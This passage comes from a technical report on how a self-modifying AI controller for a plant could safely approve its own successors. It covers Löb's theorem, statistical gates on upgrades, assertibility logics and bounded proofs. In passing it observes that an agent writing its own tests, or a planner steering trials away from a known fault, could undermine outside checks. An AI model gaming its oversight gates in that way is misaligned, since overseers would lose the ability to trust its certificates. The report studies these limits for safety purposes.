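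In the second row the allowances shrink towards 0, and so does their average, but their sum grows without limit. A result about average error, like the one in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, is therefore not enough for an endless line of upgrades. The second row's sum grows so slowly that the guarantee would outlast any real plant, but the guarantee would keep getting weaker. The sum is finite only in the last row, where the guarantee never falls below 98.9 per cent.

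A finite sum is hard to achieve in practice. In the last row, the thousandth upgrade may add a risk of only about one in 100 million. The engineers would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fault is rarer than that. A valid proof adds no error, which was Yudkowsky's original reason for relying on proofs.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* suggests that looking only one step ahead might stop noise from compounding. That may keep each core's reasoning short and accurate, but the plant still loses something from every upgrade that went slightly wrong.

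Another difficulty is that the theorem with ε compares values within one agent's system of prices. A successor that runs its own inductor has its own prices, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves open how the parent should value decisions based on those prices. So the engineers do not yet have a theorem that gives an ε to add up when they upgrade to a new program.

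### A fixed budget for statistical certificates

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), by a group at JPMorgan, describes SEA, a system that budgets for errors over a series of changes. Its language model stays frozen, but the agent can change a small component that steers the model and the *harness* of prompts and tools around it. Controllers outside the agent allow a change only after it passes a statistical test, and they record a certificate for it against a fixed total error budget.

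The tests are *anytime-valid*, which means they stay reliable even if the agent checks the results continually and stops when it likes. Such a test is like a series of bets against the claim that a change is useless. The bettor starts with $1. If the claim is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $1,000 is at most one in 1,000. A gate that accepts a change only at $1,000 therefore uses up 0.1 per cent of the budget.

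Later changes have to meet higher thresholds for the total to stay within the budget. SEA takes its spending schedule from the Statistical Gödel Machine, an earlier system whose schedule is harmonic, like the second row of the table. SEA normalises the schedule and does not fix the number of changes in advance. Without an adjustment of this kind, an endless series of harmonic allowances would add up to more than any budget.

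The budget limits the chance of ever accepting a change on misleading evidence, but not the harm from a change that passes the test correctly. A new harness could raise the average score on ordinary tasks and also introduce a rare fault that no test reveals. For a pressure limit, the engineers would therefore still need something like the 300 million trials.

SEA also avoids the hardest part of approving a successor, because no version of the agent has to approve a new judge. The frozen model and the outside controllers act as a fixed top level, but the gates can then only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces. On 52 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These were single runs, and the choice of base model made more difference than anything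 SEA added.

Most of the statistical guarantees that SEA borrows assume that the learner does not influence the source of its data, but SEA's agent affects the data it learns from and writes some of the tests that guide it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* leaves as an open conjecture that the guarantees still hold under these conditions. The plant would have the same problem if its planner could influence which trials the engineers ran, because a planner with information about a rare fault could steer every trial away from it.

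## Weaker logics, other notions of proof, and bounded proofs

Probabilistic systems avoid Löb's theorem by replacing proofs with degrees of confidence. A core can also keep using proofs but give up something the theorem depends on. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists four such conditions: the diagonal lemma, which supplies the self-referential sentence B, and the Löb conditions D1, D2 and D3. Löb's proof also assumes ordinary logic and allows proofs of any length.

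### Dropping D3

Ahrenbach works in modal logic, where the box can stand for an agent's knowledge or belief. Standard logics of knowledge have the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ", which is line 3 of the failed argument with knowledge in place of proof. They also satisfy D1, D2 and D3, so adding self-referential sentences makes them imply that the agent knows everything. Ahrenbach drops D3, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. One of his two logics instead lets the agent believe φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ.

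This remedy isn't enough, because the truth axiom leads to a contradiction even without D3. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the argument in 1960. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N".

1. If the agent knows N, then N is true, so the agent does not know N. Therefore the agent does not know N.
2. That is what N says, so N is a theorem.
3. By D1, the agent knows every theorem. So it knows N, which contradicts line 1.

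Ahrenbach wants agents to be able to reason about sentences like N, but his logics become inconsistent when N is added because they keep both the truth axiom and D1 for knowledge. His counterexample to Löb's theorem is a small model that contains no self-referential sentences.

D3 isn't optional for the plant's core, because the core's box means "T proves", and any theory that contains PA proves D3 about itself. To avoid D3, the engineers would need a theory too weak to reason fully about its own proofs.

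### A theory without multiplication

From the 1990s onward, the logician Dan Willard built consistent theories of this kind that prove their own consistency. They use subtraction and division as basic operations, so they can express "z is the product of x and y" by saying that z divided by y is x, but they cannot prove that any two numbers have a product. Each theory has an axiom stating that the theory, including this axiom, is consistent. Willard proved from outside the theories that adding this axiom causes no contradiction.

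Products matter because proofs are coded as numbers, and joining two proofs written as binary strings roughly multiplies their numbers. The ordinary argument for D2 joins a proof of φ to a proof of φ → ψ, so it fails in a theory that can't prove that products exist. The argument for D3 fails for a similar reason, since it needs a proof much longer than the one it starts from.

The same weakness would make it hard for a core to reason about programs. It could not prove that a program that writes out its input twice always produces an output, because the number encoding the output is roughly the square of the number encoding the input. The number grows even faster for the translator that expands one line of a proof into fifty. A proof that the translator is faithful has to show that a translation exists for every input, so the core could not approve even this simple upgrade.

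The consistency axiom is also less useful here than in a stronger theory. The earlier argument from consistency to line 3 turned any run of the simulation that breaks the pressure limit into a proof that it does. That proof is longer than the record of the run, and Willard's theories cannot show in general that it exists. In the versions that prove that any two numbers have a sum, the consistency axiom covers only proofs without lemmas, which can be enormously longer than ordinary ones.

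### Tolerating contradictions

In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, but in a *paraconsistent* logic it does not. One example is LP, the "logic of paradox", which Graham Priest introduced in 1979. In LP a sentence can be true, false or both. A theory based on LP can assert that whatever it proves is true without thereby proving everything.

LP gives up modus ponens, the rule that infers ψ from φ and "if φ, then ψ". In LP, "if φ, then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". If φ is both true and false, so is "not φ", and the conditional therefore counts as true even when ψ is false and not also true. This blocks the last step of Löb's proof, which infers A from □B → A and □B.

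It also blocks the parent's argument for its child. Line 4 of that argument combines "if A0 passes c, then □Safe(c)" with "if □Safe(c), then Safe(c)". If □Safe(c) is both true and false, both conditionals count as true even when A0 passes c and Safe(c) is false and not also true. So the parent has line 3 but can't use it to conclude that c is safe if A0 passes it.

One can add a stronger conditional that obeys modus ponens, but it must not let us shorten "if φ, then if φ, then ψ" to "if φ, then ψ". Otherwise the sentence "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" leads to 0 = 1, which is Curry's paradox. Even with this conditional, a proof of Safe(c) would no longer rule out a proof that c is unsafe. The core could require that no proof of unsafety exist, but a parent would then have to prove that none exists for every command its child might pass.

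### Assertibility

Weaver's proposal keeps all four conditions but gives up line 3. He adds to T a predicate, written Assert(φ) here, which means that φ is *assertible*. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a formal proof from a fixed list of axioms. The proposal relies mainly on three principles.

- *Capture*: φ → Assert(φ).
- *Implication*: Assert(φ → ψ) → (Assert(φ) → Assert(ψ)).
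- *Generality*: "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when φ(n) is assertible for every n.

The system has no axiom for inferring φ from Assert(φ), a step Weaver calls *release*. Such an axiom would amount to assuming that every justification is sound, including any that used the axiom itself. Löb's theorem also rules it out. The theorem applies to assertibility because capture is stronger than D1 and D3, and the implication principle is D2. The system can therefore prove release only for sentences it already proves.

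The *jump axiom* is a single sentence stating that all the other axioms are assertible. Capture establishes this only for each axiom separately, and there are infinitely many axioms. Call the whole system Tₐ, and let □ stand for provability in it. Tₐ proves that all its own theorems are assertible.

1. By the jump axiom, all the other axioms are assertible.
2. By capture, the jump axiom is assertible too.
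3. If φ and φ → ψ are assertible, so is ψ. This covers the system's only rule of inference.
4. By induction on the lines of a proof, every theorem is assertible.

Tₐ can also prove that its consistency is assertible. By the argument Weaver used against quantified belief, Tₐ proves that, for every n, Tₐ proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". So Tₐ proves that each of these sentences is assertible and, by generality, that the statement about all n is assertible. But Tₐ cannot prove that it is consistent.

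A liar sentence causes no contradiction. Let L be "L is not assertible". If L were true, capture would make it assertible, contradicting L, so Tₐ proves "not L". This means it is not the case that L is not assertible. In ordinary logic the two negations would cancel, making L assertible. Since capture also makes "not L" assertible, 0 = 1 would then be assertible. Weaver therefore uses *intuitionistic* logic for sentences about assertibility, in which double negations do not cancel and "φ or not φ" isn't automatic. Adding release would be worse, since Tₐ could then prove L from "not L".

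### Acting on assertibility alone

Weaver proposes that Assert(φ) permit a machine to do anything that φ would permit. This rule handles both an assistant's alert and a proof too long to write out, because □Safe(c) implies Assert(Safe(c)). It also handles the case "A or □A", since A and □A each imply Assert(A).

The rule is safe for single commands if T is sound. Weaver proved that Tₐ then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for any number of layers. The earlier command that keeps the burner low unless a search finds a contradiction in T is safe exactly if T is consistent. T cannot prove its own consistency, but Tₐ can prove that T's consistency is assertible, so the core now passes the command. As with the rule for □A, consistency alone does not make this rule safe, because with T* in place of T the core would pass every command.

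Approving a successor is harder. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose the child passes c only after checking a proof of Safe(c) in Tₐ. The parent can then prove "if the child passes c, then Assert(Safe(c))". Whether the child passes c is a matter of ordinary arithmetic, so the parent can treat the two cases separately, and in both "if the child passes c, then c is safe" is assertible. By generality, the replacement's safety is assertible, so a parent that acts on assertibility can install the child.

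But this child is stricter than its parent, because it demands a proof of Safe(c) itself. If the child also acts on Assert(Safe(c)), the parent can prove only that the replacement's safety is assertibly assertible. A core whose rule allows ten layers of Assert can approve one that allows nine, but not a copy of itself. The sentences that Tₐ proves assertible ten times over form a theory, and by Gödel's theorem, that theory cannot prove its own consistency. Limiting the number of boxes in front of Safe(c) led to the same decline from parent to child.

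Weaver tried to avoid a descent by leaving the number of layers unspecified. He added an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axiom κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for each n. The first machine acts when its goal is assertible κ₁ times over, and the second acts when its goal is assertible κ₂ times over. The first machine adds one layer to the second's κ₂, which gives the κ₁ layers it needs to approve the second, and each later machine can approve its successor in the same way. Weaver called this a nonstandard solution and assumed that his safety theorem would carry over to the enlarged system.

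An original argument, which deserves checking, suggests that it doesn't.

1. The new axioms imply that κ₁ = κₙ₊₁ + n for every n. The system can therefore prove that, for every n, it proves "κ₁ is at least n".
2. Every theorem is assertible, so "κ₁ is at least n" is assertible for every n.
3. By generality, "κ₁ is at least as large as every number" is assertible.
4. But κ₁ + 1 is larger than κ₁. So 0 = 1 is assertible, and so is every other sentence.

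A core with this design would pass every command. Fallenstein's κ avoids the problem because it is a single constant that can name any ordinary number, whereas ordinary numbers cannot satisfy all of Weaver's axioms together. Leaving Weaver's axioms out of the jump axiom would block the argument, but the parent could no longer rely on the child's proofs that use them.

Weaver also made the more modest suggestion of letting the second machine prove theorems but not act. The core then only has to trust reports of proofs, one at a time, and the rule for single commands is enough. In a self-modifying machine, this means restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, much as the fixed top level does.

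### Finite parts of a theory

The proposals so far change the logic or the notion of proof. Engineers can instead keep PA and restrict how much of it a successor uses. PA has infinitely many axioms, but any single proof uses only finitely many.

PA proves that each of its finite parts is consistent. It can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, though not for all sentences of arithmetic. It can also show that a proof from a finite part can be rewritten to stay within some fixed complexity. Every line of the rewritten proof is true, so the conclusion is true. This gives PA uniform reflection for the finite part, and T gets it the same way.

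A core that uses T can therefore approve a successor restricted to any finite part of T that the core fixes in advance, both for the pressure limit and for goals such as "eventually returns to normal". But the successor must choose a smaller part for its own successor. If each part allows induction for formulas with a fixed number of alternating quantifiers, the part that allows n + 1 proves the consistency of the part that allows n. T cannot prove the single statement that all the parts are consistent, since together they make up T. As with T+ω, the first approval limits how many can follow.

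A limit on the length of certificates also restricts the core to finitely many axioms, because a proof of at most n symbols can't contain an axiom longer than n. Any physical core has such a limit. For example, a core that reads a million symbols a second can read only about 10¹⁵ in thirty years.

### The length of a certificate of trust

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no T-proof of 0 = 1 has n or fewer symbols". T can prove Con(n) for each n by checking every string of at most n symbols, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 50ⁿ of them. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák showed that theories such as PA have much shorter proofs of Con(n), whose length is at most some fixed power of n. These proofs define truth for sentences of at most n symbols, then show that every line of a T-proof of that length is true.

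The same method proves line 3 for short certificates, meaning that if a T-proof of at most n symbols shows that c is safe, then c is safe. Con(n) alone would not be enough, because a command might break the pressure limit so late that refuting Safe(c) takes more than n symbols, and Con(n) does not rule out contradictions that long.

Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also proved a lower bound. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that a proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. Since ε can be well below 1, the gap between the two bounds is wide.

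The following calculation of the consequences for the core is original to this report. Suppose a child reads certificates of up to n symbols. Its parent must read a certificate proving line 3 for that limit, so the parent's limit must be at least the length of that certificate. The table works backwards from a last core that reads up to a million symbols, under two illustrative assumptions about the certificate's length.

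| Upgrades still to come | Limit needed if the certificate has 10n symbols | Limit needed if it has n² symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁷ | 10¹² |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁴⁸ |
| 9 | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰⁷² |

A core that can read 10¹⁵ symbols could allow nine successive upgrades under the first assumption but only one under the second. Every generation uses the same theory, but each has a smaller reading limit than the last.

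Nobody has shown that the limit must shrink. To approve a copy of itself, a core with limit n would need a certificate of at most n symbols. Adding a few symbols to that certificate would give a proof of Con(m) for some m slightly below n. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols is an open question. If it has none, no core of this kind can approve a copy with its own limit. A proof of that length would leave a self-approving core possible but not guaranteed, because line 3 might need a longer proof than Con(n) does.

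Duclaux and colleagues use a small program to show why proving some facts about a bounded search takes more symbols than the search allows. The program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will answer no. If it finds one, it answers yes, and otherwise it answers no. Such a proof would have a false conclusion, so a sound theory doesn't contain one, and the program answers no. The theory can prove this by following the whole search, but any proof of it has more than k symbols. In the plant, proving that a core with limit k will never pass a certain command can likewise take more symbols than the core can read. The usual remedy for unlimited provers is to move to a stronger theory, but a limited prover can only move to a larger limit.

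The engineers can avoid the shrinking limit if the faithfulness clause compares a new core with an *unlimited* checker for T. A core with any limit is then faithful, because it accepts only T-proofs, so raising the limit is an ordinary upgrade. As before, this relies on the engineers' assumption that T is consistent.

### Bounded versions of Löb's theorem

It would be much shorter to prove line 3 once for all limits and then fill in the number. Writing a number k in binary takes only about log k symbols, so the certificate would hardly grow as k increased. For a fixed command, the original Löb's theorem already rules this out, because every proof falls within some limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the result to statements that change with the limit, such as "the core with limit k is safe".

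□ₖφ means that φ has a T-proof of at most k symbols. In the simplest form of the theorem, if T proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once, then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. So if T has one general proof that short proofs of p(k) are trustworthy, those short proofs add nothing for large k, because T already proves p(k). If p(k) is false for some k above the threshold, T has a false theorem.

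The proof follows Löb's, but counts symbols.

1. Let g(k) be a smaller limit, such as (log k)².
2. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a formula B(k) that T proves equivalent to "if B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
3. Suppose that B(k) has such a proof. Combining it with the proof that such a proof exists gives a proof of p(k). For large k, this has at most k symbols.
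4. By the assumption, p(k) is then true. So T has a single proof that B(k) holds for every large k.
5. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. By step 4, p(k) follows.

Step 3 uses a bounded form of D3. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the theory must be able to prove that fact with a second proof that is not too much longer. Critch expected the second proof's length to be proportional to ℓ in practical provers, but his theorem allows it to grow faster. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound for a specific extension of PA. It is a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, which is still small enough because ℓ is only a power of log k. They checked the theorem in Lean, and 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines went into this bound. AI agents wrote most of the code, but Lean's kernel checks every proof.

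The theorem can also be used to show that programs will cooperate. Critch considers a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate with it. For large k, two copies of FairBot cooperate, although they might seem bound to wait for each other until both searches fail. If there is a short proof that they cooperate, each finds it and cooperates, so the theorem applies. Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them first got it wrong or gave an invalid argument. Two reactor cores could coordinate in this way, each releasing its reserve coolant once it has a proof that the other will.

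The same self-fulfilling proofs can defeat a badly written acceptance rule. An earlier example was the rule that accepts φ if T proves φ or proves that this rule accepts φ, which ends up accepting everything. Suppose the engineers limit both kinds of proof to k symbols, and let p(k) be "the rule with limit k accepts the command to shut the relief valve and run the burner at full power". T proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once, by the definition of the rule. So the rule accepts the command for every large enough k, and the theorem doesn't give the threshold.
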